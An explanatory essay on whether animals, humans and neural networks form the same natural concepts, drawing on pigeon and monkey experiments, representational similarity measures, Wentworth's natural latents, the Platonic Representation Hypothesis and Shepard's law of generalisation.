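# Do animals, people and machines share natural concepts?

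## Concepts, and how to study them in minds that cannot describe them

A natural concept is a grouping such as *tree*, *water* or *person* that a mind forms from ordinary experience, without being given a definition. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such groupings belong to the world or to the minds that use them. Psychologists began to bring experimental evidence to this disagreement once they found ways to test animals. Researchers now also test artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and are built from simple connected units.

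In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland gave pigeons food for pecking at photographs with people in them, and none for pecking at other photographs. The birds learned to pick out the ones with people, and then did the same with photographs they had never seen, as Pusch, Clark and colleagues (2022) recount in *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*. A person can do this without any training. An image classifier, a network trained on labelled pictures to label new ones, can do it too. All three mostly give the same answers, but they could do so even if the pigeon relied on skin tones, the classifier relied on the places where people tend to pose, and only the person understood what a person is. Showing that they share a concept therefore takes more evidence than matching answers.

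### What sharing a concept could mean

Pusch and colleagues define a *category* as a group of things that a learner treats as alike because they share perceptible features. They define a *concept* as a mental grouping that guides inference or action. Its members may not look alike; an egg and a lettuce, for example, are both food. *Concept Learning in Animals* (Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, 2008) uses "perceptual concepts" for what Pusch and colleagues would call categories, so a headline about concepts in pigeons may be about categories or concepts in Pusch and colleagues' sense.

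An *abstraction* is a learner's internal summary of a thing, which keeps some information and drops the rest, as a silhouette keeps the outline and drops the colour. A *representation* is the pattern of activity, in the learner's neurons or network units, that stands for an input.

The claim that the pigeon, the person and the classifier share the concept *person* might mean only that they sort photographs the same way. It might instead mean that they organise them alike internally, so that in each of them the pattern for a child on a beach is closer to the pattern for a man in an office than to the pattern for an empty beach. Or it might mean that they draw the same inferences. A person who spots a figure in a photograph also expects it to need food and to answer when spoken to, whereas the pigeon expects grain and the classifier's task ends when it produces the label. Evidence for one of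 these claims is weak evidence for the others, and much confusion comes from treating a result about sorting as a result about inference.

### Tests on behaviour

A pigeon that sorts eighty photographs correctly may have memorised them. Experimenters usually check for this with a *transfer test*, in which they show the learner new items and see whether it still sorts them correctly. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, ran whole sessions of new slides. They scored each session by estimating the chance that a slide containing the object drew faster pecking than a slide without it. A bird that cannot tell the slides apart scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The birds did about as well on new slides as in training.

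Passing a test with new items shows that the learner did not rely solely on memory of the training items, but it rules out little else. As *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization* points out, members of an everyday category look alike, so a learner may be able to sort them without abstraction. It can even rely on a single feature, such as the colour red. The mistakes therefore deserve as much attention as the score. In *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, D'Amato and Van Sant (1988) tested seven monkeys and analysed their errors in detail, even though all seven transferred to new slides of people on first sight. An animal may also not recognise that a photograph depicts anything. *‘Do I know you?’*, a study of kea parrots, treats understanding that a flat image refers to a real object as an achievement in its own right.

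Another control tests whether animals already see members of a human category as similar before training. The experimenter trains some animals on real categories and others on the same pictures sorted at random, so that each group mixes cats, flowers, cars and chairs. Every picture has a correct answer in both conditions. Zentall and colleagues describe a version with four response keys, where chance is 25% correct. After about forty days, pigeons reached 79% on the real categories and 44% on the random groups. Rote learning can account for the rise from 25% to 44%. The real categories produced higher scores because cats already resemble one another to a pigeon, so what it learns about one cat carries over to others. The control does not show why pigeons see cats as similar, which is the point on which rival views of shared concepts differ.

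Neither method tests inference, so experimenters use *match-to-sample* for that. In the usual set-up for pigeons, described in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, the middle one of three keys shows a sample, the two side keys show comparisons, and a peck at the right comparison earns food. In the simplest version, the right choice is the one identical to the sample, red for red and green for green. To find out whether the bird has learned a rule about sameness, the experimenter then switches to new stimuli, which is hard to do properly. In one experiment, pigeons trained on red and green did reasonably well with yellow and blue. But pigeons code yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, as *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* notes, so the colours were hardly new to them. Failure is ambiguous too, because novelty disturbs pigeons, and that alone lowers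 their accuracy.

A variant makes the correct choice arbitrary and gives several samples the same answer. Zentall and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. The bird learns to choose a circle after either a red light or vertical lines, and a dot after either a green light or horizontal lines.
2. It then learns something new about the colours only: blue after red, white after green.
3. On the test, the lines appear with blue and white, a combination it has never met.

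Most of the pigeons chose blue after vertical lines, as if what they had learned about red also applied to the lines. Red light and vertical lines look nothing alike, so this grouping is a concept and not just a category, and the bird uses it to apply an old lesson to a new case. How it does so is less clear, but one proposal is that vertical lines remind the bird of the circle it expects to follow, which it has meanwhile come to associate with blue. Two linked associations would then fully explain the choice.

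Behaviour can also give a rough picture of internal organisation. In a 1982 experiment, which Zentall and colleagues also report, rhesus monkeys saw two pictures in succession and moved a lever one way if the pictures were identical and the other way if they differed. The researchers used the monkeys' mistakes to map the pictures, placing those they often confused close together. All the fruit fell in one region, human faces lay near monkey faces, and trees lay near flowers.

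### Measures of internal agreement

Researchers can record a representation directly, using electrodes in a brain or access to a network's internals. For each input, they get a list of numbers, one per neuron or unit. Lists from two systems can't be compared number by number, because the twelfth neuron in one brain has no counterpart in another, and two networks may have different numbers of units.

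*Representational similarity* avoids the problem by comparing the relations between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. For *n* inputs, researchers measure how similar the patterns for each pair are within one system, which gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 numbers. They do the same in the other system and correlate the two sets. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) explains that the method works across different network designs and even different organisms because it doesn't require matching individual neurons. The method can also compare items other than objects. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) starts from ratings of 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning, and compares people with language models on how similar the ten dimensions are to each other.

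*Nearest-neighbour overlap* is the share of an item's closest few neighbours in one system that are also among its closest few in the other, averaged over items. It ignores the large distances. *Predictivity* uses the raw activity. It fits a linear rule on some inputs, predicting each unit in one system from a weighted sum of the other's units, and then measures how well the rule predicts responses to the remaining inputs.

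A small example shows how these measures work. One mind sorts four objects by shape, putting the apple with the ball and the banana with the stick. Another sorts them by kind, putting the apple with the banana as fruit and the ball with the stick as playthings. Let the distance be 1 between objects a mind treats as alike and 3 between objects it treats as unlike.

| Pair | Sorted by shape | Sorted by kind |
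|---|---|---|
| apple, ball | 1 | 3 |
| apple, banana | 3 | 1 |
| apple, stick | 3 | 3 |
| ball, banana | 3 | 3 |
| ball, stick | 3 | 1 |
| banana, stick | 1 | 3 |

The average distance in each column is 7/3, so an alike pair sits 4/3 below the average and an unlike pair 2/3 above it. Multiplying the two deviations for each pair gives −8/9 for each of the four pairs on which the minds disagree and 4/9 for each of the two on which they agree, for a total of −24/9. Each column's squared deviations add up to 48/9, so the correlation is −24/48, or −0.5. Nearest-neighbour overlap is zero, compared with about one in three by chance. The apple's closest neighbour is the ball in one mind and the banana in the other, and the remaining objects also have different closest neighbours in the two minds.

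But an experimenter who showed these two minds only apples and sticks would find perfect agreement, because shape and kind both separate an apple from a stick. A banana would expose the difference, because it is a fruit like the apple but shaped more like the stick. Transfer tests need new items that the candidate rules would sort differently, and many new items don't qualify.

Predictivity can disagree with the other two measures. Suppose each mind has two units, one for shape and one for kind. In the shape-sorter, the shape unit is 0 for round things and 3 for long ones, while the kind unit is 0 for fruit and 1 for playthings. In the kind-sorter, the two scales are swapped. The distances are almost the same as in the table (pairs that differ in both respects are about 3.2 apart). Every object still has a different nearest neighbour in each mind, and the correlation is still negative, at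 about −0.4. But a linear rule that divides one unit by 3 and multiplies the other by 3 predicts either mind from the other without error. The two minds hold the same information about the objects but weight it differently. Whether that counts as sharing concepts depends on whether the claim was about the information a mind holds or about which objects it treats as alike.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show that networks can give the same answers while differing in their internal organisation. They study networks in which a first set of weights W₁ turns the input *x* into the hidden representation *h* = W₁*x*, and a second set W₂ turns *h* into the output W₂*h*. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. However, if H holds the hidden patterns for all inputs, the similarities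 among them change from HᵀH to HᵀQᵀQH. These similarities stay the same only when Q just rotates or reflects the patterns, because QᵀQ is then the identity matrix. They use this freedom to build a network that places items in a hierarchy correctly while its hidden patterns, plotted as points, trace the shape of an elephant.

Conversely, networks with the same internal similarities can compute different things. For comparing minds, it matters more when networks that compute the same thing are free to differ internally. Robustness to noise in the network's own weights removes this freedom, and so does keeping the weights as small as the task allows, in which case the training data fix the similarities completely. Robustness to noise in the input does not remove it, and neither does low error on new inputs, so a network can pass a transfer test with more or less arbitrary internal similarities.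 Braun and colleagues prove these results only for two-layer linear networks, though their simulations of nonlinear ones point the same way. If the results hold widely, internal agreement between two systems is a separate finding from agreement in their answers and needs its own explanation.

### When two capacities count as the same

People can agree on all the measurements and still disagree about whether a pigeon has the same capacity as a person. The philosophy paper *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (Boyle 2023, *Noûs*) describes how such disputes usually stall, with both sides having the same evidence. Rats will free a companion from a restraining cage, sometimes to their own disadvantage, and the experimenters took this for a rodent form of empathy. Sceptics replied that nobody had shown the rats to be aiming at the companion's welfare. An optimist can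 answer that human empathy would fail such a strict standard too, since people feel moved to hug someone even when the hug will only upset that person more. A similar dispute followed the Go-playing program AlphaGo's 2016 win over the champion Lee Sedol, which was helped by a move no human would have played. Some people called AlphaGo creative, others objected that it could do nothing but play Go, and an optimist could reply that creativity may be confined to one field.

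Boyle proposes treating such questions as questions about natural kinds, the categories a science needs to explain and predict well. These kinds differ between scientific domains. Some Alaskan islands have brown bears that descend from crosses between polar and brown bears and can breed with both. A geneticist has reason to count them as polar bears, but an ecologist does not, because they have a different ecological role from polar bears. Neither is mistaken, and if they disagree, the cause is what Boyle calls "domain mismatch". The same applies to empathy in rats. Someone studying disorders of human empathy will look for shared biology, someone tracing its origins for shared descent, and someone studying why it evolves at all for similar evolutionary pressures.

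Boyle considers a worry raised by the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall, that natural kinds would then depend on what investigators happen to care about. Boyle answers that interests settle which domain people study, while the domain settles which categories work in it. That seems right as far as it goes, but it means there is no longer an answer to the unqualified question of whether a pigeon has the concept *person*. Boyle accepts this and calls the question something like a category mistake.

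Comparing mechanisms instead of capacities doesn't help either, because researchers still have to choose a level of description. Mental simulation in people depends heavily on the hippocampus, which cuttlefish and AlphaGo both lack. The mechanisms therefore differ in terms of brain tissue, but they may match when described more abstractly, as steps in processing information. The measures of internal agreement involve the same choice, since a researcher who reports predictivity has already decided that differences of weighting don't count.

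Researchers comparing the pigeon, the person and the classifier should say what the comparison is for. Agreement in sorting may be enough to predict which photographs a pigeon will peck at. Explaining how brains recognise people also requires evidence about internal organisation, and predicting what a machine will do about the people it detects requires evidence about inference. Boyle also borrows a useful check from the philosopher David Chalmers, which is to ban the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "concept", two researchers might still disagree about whether a pigeon that learns something new about one photographed person will apply it to the next, which they can test by experiment.

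People have explained agreement between minds in three ways. On the *world-given view*, minds converge because the structure of the world favours certain concepts. On the *shared-pressure view*, they converge only to the extent that their data, limits and tasks are alike. On the *observer-relative view*, which concepts are natural depends on the observer's senses, body and purposes, so a pigeon and a person will agree only where these match.

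## The view that the world itself supplies the concepts

The world-given view grew out of the philosophy of *natural kinds*, which are groupings that exist whether or not anyone has thought of them. Gold is the usual example. A chemist who measures the melting point of one piece of gold can expect the next piece to melt at the same temperature, whereas measuring the melting point of one thing bought on a Tuesday reveals nothing about the buyer's other Tuesday purchases. Believers in natural kinds hold that predictions about gold work because of what gold is, so a mind looking for useful concepts will tend to arrive at the concept of gold.

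In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", the philosopher W. V. Quine asked why human predictions of this sort work so often. He argued that people are born with a sense of which things resemble one another, and extend what they learn about one thing to whatever seems similar. Quine credited natural selection for the match between this inborn sense and the world, since creatures that generalised badly tended to die before they could reproduce. He also thought science improves on this sense. For example, zoologists group the marsupial mouse with the kangaroo, even though it looks more like an ordinary mouse.

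Species are hard to treat as natural kinds because their members may have no single feature in common. The philosopher Richard Boyd answered that a kind can be a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Tigers mostly have stripes, four legs and a meat-eater's teeth because common descent and interbreeding produce these features together, and a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. On this account, a mind that notices part of the cluster can predict the rest. But neither Quine nor Boyd offered a way to calculate which groupings are natural in a given system, and later work has tried to supply one.

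### Summaries that matter at a distance

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, and in 2021 he set out a plan for testing it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He divides it into three claims:

1. *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters far away from the system.
2. *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
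3. *Convergence*: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth uses a gear to illustrate what he means by a summary. A gear consists of a vast number of jostling atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox one needs only the angle through which the gear has turned. In his account, chaos makes the other details useless for prediction. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their positions grows until their earlier arrangement no longer helps predict later ones. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed, so a mind trying to predict the state of the box an hour later would have little else to use.

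Some of Wentworth's examples are weaker evidence than they look. Engineers design gears and resistors so that one number will describe them, so it is unsurprising that one number does. He also notes that scientists can make a sled slide at a consistent speed by controlling perhaps a dozen variables out of billions, and that every science has found something similar. But sciences may have flourished where a few variables suffice and stalled elsewhere. Wentworth himself treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. To test them, he proposes running detailed simulations, computing what information reaches distant parts of the simulated system, and checking whether that information is compact and whether people recognise it.

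He thought that showing convergence would require theorems about which minds learn which abstractions in which environments, and in 2021 he was not sure what those theorems should state. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review and critique of his programme, separates the idea that many minds learn similar abstractions from the idea that one particular piece of mathematics describes them. Minds could converge even if the mathematics is wrong, and the mathematics could correctly describe an abstraction that few minds use.

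### Natural latents

Two models can make identical predictions but explain them in entirely different ways, a problem that Quine also made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when the parts of one such model will still translate into the parts of the other. They focus on *latents*, unobserved variables that a model uses to explain its observations. The bias of a coin is a latent because people infer it from the flips they see.

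*Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) introduces its answer with a pair of drawings. One person draws random purple and green lines on a sheet of paper, copies only the green lines and sends the copy to a friend, who adds new purple lines at random. The two finished pictures have only the green lines in common. Someone who already has the green lines can learn nothing more about one picture by studying the other, a condition called *mediation*. Someone who has either picture alone can recover the green lines from it, a condition called *redundancy*. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

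In symbols, let X₁ and X₂ be the two parts of a system and Λ a latent. Mediation means that the parts are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ for which Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Few real variables meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow errors, which they measure in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A latent is approximately redundant if knowing either part alone leaves, on average, only a small number of bits of uncertainty about it.

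Their central theorem is that any latent Λ′ that is redundant across the parts must be a function of any latent Λ that mediates between them. In the exact case, the two parts are independent once the value of Λ is fixed, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of Λ therefore determines a single value of Λ′.

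It follows that a natural latent is the smallest mediator. The whole first picture also mediates between the two pictures, but it contains a lot of purple that isn't needed along with the green lines. A natural latent is also the largest redundant variable. For instance, the number of green lines can be recovered from either picture, but anyone who has the lines can count them. If two people each find a natural latent over the same parts, each can work out the other's from their own.

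The theorem about translation concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, and makes three assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts.
2. Their models assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in those parts.
3. In each agent's own model, the agent's latent mediates between the parts.

Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" follows from the central theorem. The "only if" holds because Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since anyone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. He could equally use X₂. To be certain in both cases, Alice needs a latent that is a function of each part alone, which is what redundancy means.

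The guarantee holds for any Bob who meets the assumptions, however his mind works, which makes it attractive to someone who thinks the world supplies the concepts. It weakens only gradually as mediation and redundancy become less exact. With two parts, Bob's latent leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's, where ε is the error in mediation and δ the error in redundancy.

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is a more serious problem, because no two real minds will agree exactly. In the discussion beneath the online version of the paper, one of its authors concedes that the theorem doesn't always hold when predictions agree only approximately, though a version based on algorithmic information does. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies a similar problem for transducers, which are models with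 hidden states that take in actions and give out observations. Some simple behaviours have transducers so different in structure that no approximate map connects them. In linear transducers of finite size, however, a small difference in behaviour produces only a proportionally small difference between the most compact models. A comparable result holds for transducers whose current state, action and observation fully determine the next hidden state. Approximate agreement about the world can therefore be enough for some kinds of model but not others, and we don't yet know which kind a brain resembles.

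### Two observers and one coin

Suppose that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. One observer watches 1,000 flips, a second observer watches another 1,000, and neither sees the other's flips. Once the bias is known, the first batch holds no further information about the second, so the bias mediates between them exactly. Each observer can also estimate the bias from one batch, with a typical error of

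√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000) ≈ 0.0145

or about 0.015. Their two estimates will typically differ by about √2 times as much, or 0.02. The observers have no flips in common, but both will conclude that the coin lands heads about seven times in ten.

How much the two observers share depends on how precisely they describe the coin's bias. If both round their estimates to the nearest tenth, they will agree on 0.7 more than 99% of the time. If they round to the nearest hundredth, they will agree only about one time in five. To agree as reliably to another decimal place, they would need a hundred times as many flips, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of flips.

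Adding finer digits can even stop a variable from being a natural latent. Suppose someone replaces the bias with the exact total, say 1,405 heads in 2,000 flips. The total fails both conditions. A person who knows it and sees 703 heads in one batch can deduce that the other batch had exactly 702, so the batches are no longer independent. Neither batch alone reveals the total. *Natural Latents: The Math* makes the same point about die rolls and attributes the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents to this problem. The small uncertainty about the bias is essential, because without it the variable would include details of particular flips.

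Wentworth and Lorell work out a version in which the bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the shared variable is whether a batch has more heads or more tails. Someone who has seen one batch is left with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. Nearly all of this comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, for which the majority could go either way. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. For the coin with bias 0.7, the majority is almost certain to be heads, since a batch with fewer than 500 heads would be nearly fourteen standard errors from the expected result.

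If each observation is a single flip instead of a batch, there is no natural latent. A variable recoverable from one flip could hold at most one bit, the result of that flip, and that result can't be recovered from another flip. A natural latent requires enough data to recover the same fact from more than one part of it.

The exact bias also does not quite meet the strict redundancy condition, because no batch determines it exactly. *Natural Latents: The Math* uses a looser condition, which requires only that the parts carry the same information about the latent. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that a strict latent exists wherever a looser one does, but they withdrew the proof after finding a "fatal flaw". The strict guarantee therefore applies most cleanly to coarse facts, such as which side the coin favours.

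### Which parts of the world

Most of the world doesn't divide into parts as obviously as a series of coin flips does. Two pistons that push against each other, each full of gas at its own temperature, share only their pressure. Within either piston, separate regions of gas share a temperature, a pressure and a density. Pressure is therefore a natural latent between the pistons, while temperature is part of a natural latent only within each piston.

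A believer in the world-given view can accept this, because once someone has chosen the parts, physics determines the rest. Often the choice hardly matters, since almost any two well-separated regions of gas in one piston will yield the same variables. The choice is harder for the concept *dog*, because a single dog may have only three legs, so nobody could learn the general properties of dogs from it. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* therefore takes the parts to be large random sets of dogs, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 in each, because any such set would reveal roughly the same general properties. But collecting those sets seems to require the concept of a dog.

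The post admits that this looks circular and proposes to find the sets by clustering, which means looking for groups of things that lie close together when plotted by their features. A reader objected that there are endless features one could plot, and that people choose fur, barking and genomes because they already know what dogs are like. The objection seems fair. It means that part of forming a concept happens before the clustering begins, and an observer's senses may do some of that part. The clusters could still be real, since a cluster in fur and barking may well turn up again in bones and genes, as Boyd's account would predict.

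### What a learner will use

Even with the parts fixed, a mind may not use the natural latent. Bob could memorise all 1,000 flips in his batch, in order, and use that list as his latent. The coin's approximate bias could still be calculated from what he knows, and Alice could translate, but Bob would have no concept of bias. The theorem identifies which variables two minds can share, but does not predict which ones either will use.

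A reviewer of *Natural Latents: The Math* gives a more realistic case. A mind with a great deal of computing power might drop the concept *tree* and keep a complete catalogue of types of tree. The mind would still contain the information in *tree*, so the theorem would hold, but someone who looked inside it might not find a concept that behaved like *tree*.

Wentworth and Lorell reply that real minds work under constraints that favour natural latents. Memory is limited, and the world is too complicated for a mind to know in advance what it will need to predict, so its best policy is to keep everything that might be relevant and discard the rest. A natural latent is the smallest variable that keeps everything relevant, so a mind with limited memory will tend to store it. A mind that must avoid being misled by one odd observation will prefer variables that it can recover from many different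 observations, and a natural latent is the most informative of these.

A further argument comes from how people learn words. A one-megabyte image consists of eight million bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, and the number of ways to divide them into dogs and non-dogs is 2 raised to that power. A learner with no leanings would need about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ labelled pictures to work out which division a speaker had in mind, but people need only one to five. They must therefore have narrowed the candidates down to a few before anyone said the word, and different people must have arrived at much the same few, even though they had seen different dogs. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* concludes that words refer to things that any typical sample would reveal, which is close to the redundancy condition.

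The argument shows convincingly that people share a short list of candidates, but it is less convincing about where the list came from. People also have similar brains, and Quine's inborn sense of similarity could narrow the candidates just as well as the world could. To separate these two explanations, one would need learners that reach the same short list with different brains or with none.

The same post acknowledges that the argument from limited memory also has a gap. The general properties of dogs include a genome of about 1.2 gigabytes, which nobody has memorized or could infer from watching dogs. People don't store this latent, but they behave as if it existed, treating dogs as separate instances of something with general properties, most of which they don't know. According to the post, why this should be useful is an open research question.

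This reply also requires the world-given view to make a claim about learners. Even if natural latents belong to the world, given a choice of parts, the reply depends on the learner having limited memory and needing to predict many things. A mind without those constraints could still memorise everything, as Bob might.

### Why general-purpose networks might converge

Researchers in machine learning have made a separate argument that starts from the learner. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data and for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the things outside. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learned enough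 from either would recover the same world behind them. The paper measures agreement between existing networks and gives three reasons to expect it to increase.

The argument begins with the number of tasks a network must perform. Each task rules out some representations, since a network that must tell dogs from cats can't represent them identically. Fewer representations therefore work for a hundred tasks than for ten. The network's size also matters. If there is a best representation, a small network may only be able to approximate it, and two small networks may approximate it differently. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it.

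Size alone could make convergence less likely, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Huh and colleagues therefore also propose that networks are biased towards simple solutions. Training often includes penalties on large weights, and networks seem to end up with simple fits even without them. If this bias grows with size, as they suppose, larger networks will converge on simple solutions.

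Huh and colleagues need the bias towards simplicity more than this summary suggests, because an argument from tasks alone would establish less than they want. Adding tasks narrows down the information that the network must keep. It doesn't remove the internal freedom that Braun and colleagues found in two-layer linear networks, since the second layer can undo a scrambling of the first however many outputs there are. Keeping the weights small does narrow down how the network arranges the information.

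The emphasis on tasks still has some theoretical support. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) gives a theorem suggesting that convergence depends on whether the tasks together cover everything that varies in the underlying data. It also suggests that a tight energy budget could make networks more alike by removing superfluous activity, whereas Huh and colleagues worry that energy limits might push specialised systems towards shortcuts and so make them less alike. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger may depend on the range of tasks.

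None of this settles what the networks would converge to. Huh and colleagues answer with a proof about an idealised world, in which reality is a sequence of separate events. Every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same picture or the same sentence. The learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell those that occurred close together in time from those that someone drew at random. It gives each observation *a* a list of numbers *f*(*a*), and it judges a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training pushes this sum towards

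*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))] + a constant

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of *a* and *b*. The logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information* of the two, a measure of how much more often they occur together than chance would produce.

Suppose that lightning and thunder each make up 1% of observations, and that 0.5% of nearby pairs consist of lightning followed by thunder. Chance would produce 0.01%, so the pair is fifty times more common than chance, and the learner should score it at log 50, or about 3.9, plus the constant. A learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only sentences will both arrive at that score, because each picture and each sentence corresponds to one event, which makes the pair equally common in both kinds of data. The same is true of every other pair, so the two learners end up with the same representational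 similarities. Colour offers some evidence that real data behave this way. Huh and colleagues derived distances between colours from how often they occur together in photographs and, separately, in text, and both sets roughly matched the distances that people perceive.

In this proof, the two learners share a record of which things occur together. That record reflects facts about the world, but it isn't obviously a set of natural kinds. It gives thunder and lightning a high score, and would presumably do the same for a dog and its lead, whereas a zoologist would group the dog with the wolf. Huh and colleagues call their proposal just one candidate for what the representations converge to, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still have no consensus on this.

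The proof also assumes that pictures and sentences lose no information, but real ones lose a great deal. A description of a total eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases, Huh and colleagues suggest the weaker claim that two representations can agree only up to the amount of information their inputs share. They found that longer and more detailed captions made language models' representations more similar to those of vision models. They also concede that some of the convergence may come from researchers steering networks towards human-like representations by building systems to imitate people.

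Finally, they restrict the argument to systems that have to do many things well. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each might work better with shortcuts that don't represent reality at all. An animal that eats one kind of food in one kind of habitat could be more like the lane-keeping program than like a general-purpose network.

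## The view that shared pressures produce shared concepts

Both arguments for the world-given view rely on something that learners have in common, such as limited memory or a wide range of tasks. Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment at Charles University in Prague, makes these shared conditions central in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026). He proposes that separate minds arrive at the same abstraction when they learn in similar environments under similar pressures. If either changes, the agreement may disappear.

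Kulveit's model is convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because all of them had to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid hunt in the same water but look nothing like them, because the shark's shape depends on a backbone, which evolved only once and which squid don't have. Kulveit expects a learner's higher-level abstractions to depend in the same way on which lower-level ones it already has, though he leaves the details for later.

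Animals with very different bodies may evolve similar minds. Coombs and Trestman (2025), in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, argue that three groups evolved complex cognition independently: vertebrates, cephalopods such as the octopus, and arthropods, which include insects. They think a small set of pivotal traits helped all three. This makes it plausible that an octopus and a dolphin share some concepts, but two animals can both be clever without grouping things in the same way.

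### Compression

Some pressures act on nearly every learner. Computation uses energy, so any physical mind benefits from storing what it knows in fewer bits. Kulveit considers this pressure towards compression one of the strongest.

Sorting things into kinds is one way to compress information about them. Suppose a learner has met 1,000 animals and recorded twenty yes-or-no features of each, which takes 20,000 bits. If the animals belong to two kinds, and each differs from the typical member of its kind in exactly one feature, the learner can store the two typical members (40 bits), one bit per animal for its kind, and five bits per animal to identify the feature that differs. The total is 6,040 bits, less than a third of the original.

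Treating something as an object makes it much simpler to describe. Kulveit estimates that an atom-by-atom description of an apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, whereas a handful of variables such as position and momentum are often enough to predict what it will do. Arithmetic also reduces how much a learner has to store, since one that knows 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't need separate facts about apples, sheep and coins. He therefore expects basic ideas such as bodies in space to turn up in animal brains, human brains, vision models and even video compression programs.

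But compression on this scale requires a learner to discard information, and the need to compress doesn't determine which information to discard. An apple's position and momentum predict where it will land but not whether it is rotten. A learner that catches apples and one that eats them could compress equally well and keep different information.

### Which environments learners share

Learners also converge because they learn from similar surroundings, and Kulveit distinguishes four levels of similarity. The widest is physics, since every mind in the universe meets objects that persist, causes that precede effects, and the same conservation laws. He would therefore expect aliens to discover arithmetic, geometry, causal structure, approximate objects and ways of converting between points of view.

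The second level is scale. People deal mostly with things that measure around a metre, last around a second and weigh around a kilogram. Aliens who lived at that scale and acted in similar environments should also have concepts like *solid object*, *liquid*, *container*, *path*, *tool* and *obstacle*. A creature the size of a bacterium might not, because water is so thick at that size that a swimmer stops almost as soon as it stops pushing. Kulveit also includes *market*, but that concept seems to need more than a common scale, since only creatures that own things and want different things have a reason to trade.

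Third, Kulveit expects minds that rely on vision to learn different abstractions from minds that rely on sonar or smell, but he doesn't say which concepts would differ. A reader of his post replied that creatures with different senses should still share many abstractions, with only a few unique to each.

The last level is human culture. Aliens who studied the Earth or learned from human data should also acquire *apple*, *chair*, *money*, *smile* and *promise*. Kulveit adds that neural networks are already alien minds of a kind, and that a fairly general one trained on raw photographs does learn *apple*. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people took the photographs and chose what to centre in them.

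### Shepard's law

The best-studied example of different creatures solving the same problem in the same way comes from psychology. A bird that falls ill after eating a butterfly has to decide which other butterflies to avoid. If it avoids only those that look exactly the same, it will soon be ill again, because no two look exactly alike. But avoiding all butterflies would mean missing a lot of food.

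Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that all such creatures extend what they have learned according to one rule. The tendency to treat one thing like another falls with the distance *d* between them as

*g*(*d*) = exp(−*d*/*k*)

where *k* sets how quickly it falls. If the tendency halves at one step, it is a quarter at two steps and an eighth at three. A straight line that halved at one step would reach zero at two.

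Researchers measure this distance in a *psychological space* rather than a physical one. The space is a map of similarities, like the one made from the rhesus monkeys' mistakes. As Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Shepard's method assumes only that similarity falls with distance, so the exponential shape of the curve is a finding.

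Shepard found this pattern of generalisation in people's responses to geometric shapes, colours, speech sounds and Morse code, and in pigeons' responses to colours. In *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, Cheng (2000) found it in honeybees, which generalised this way about both their distance from a landmark and its direction.

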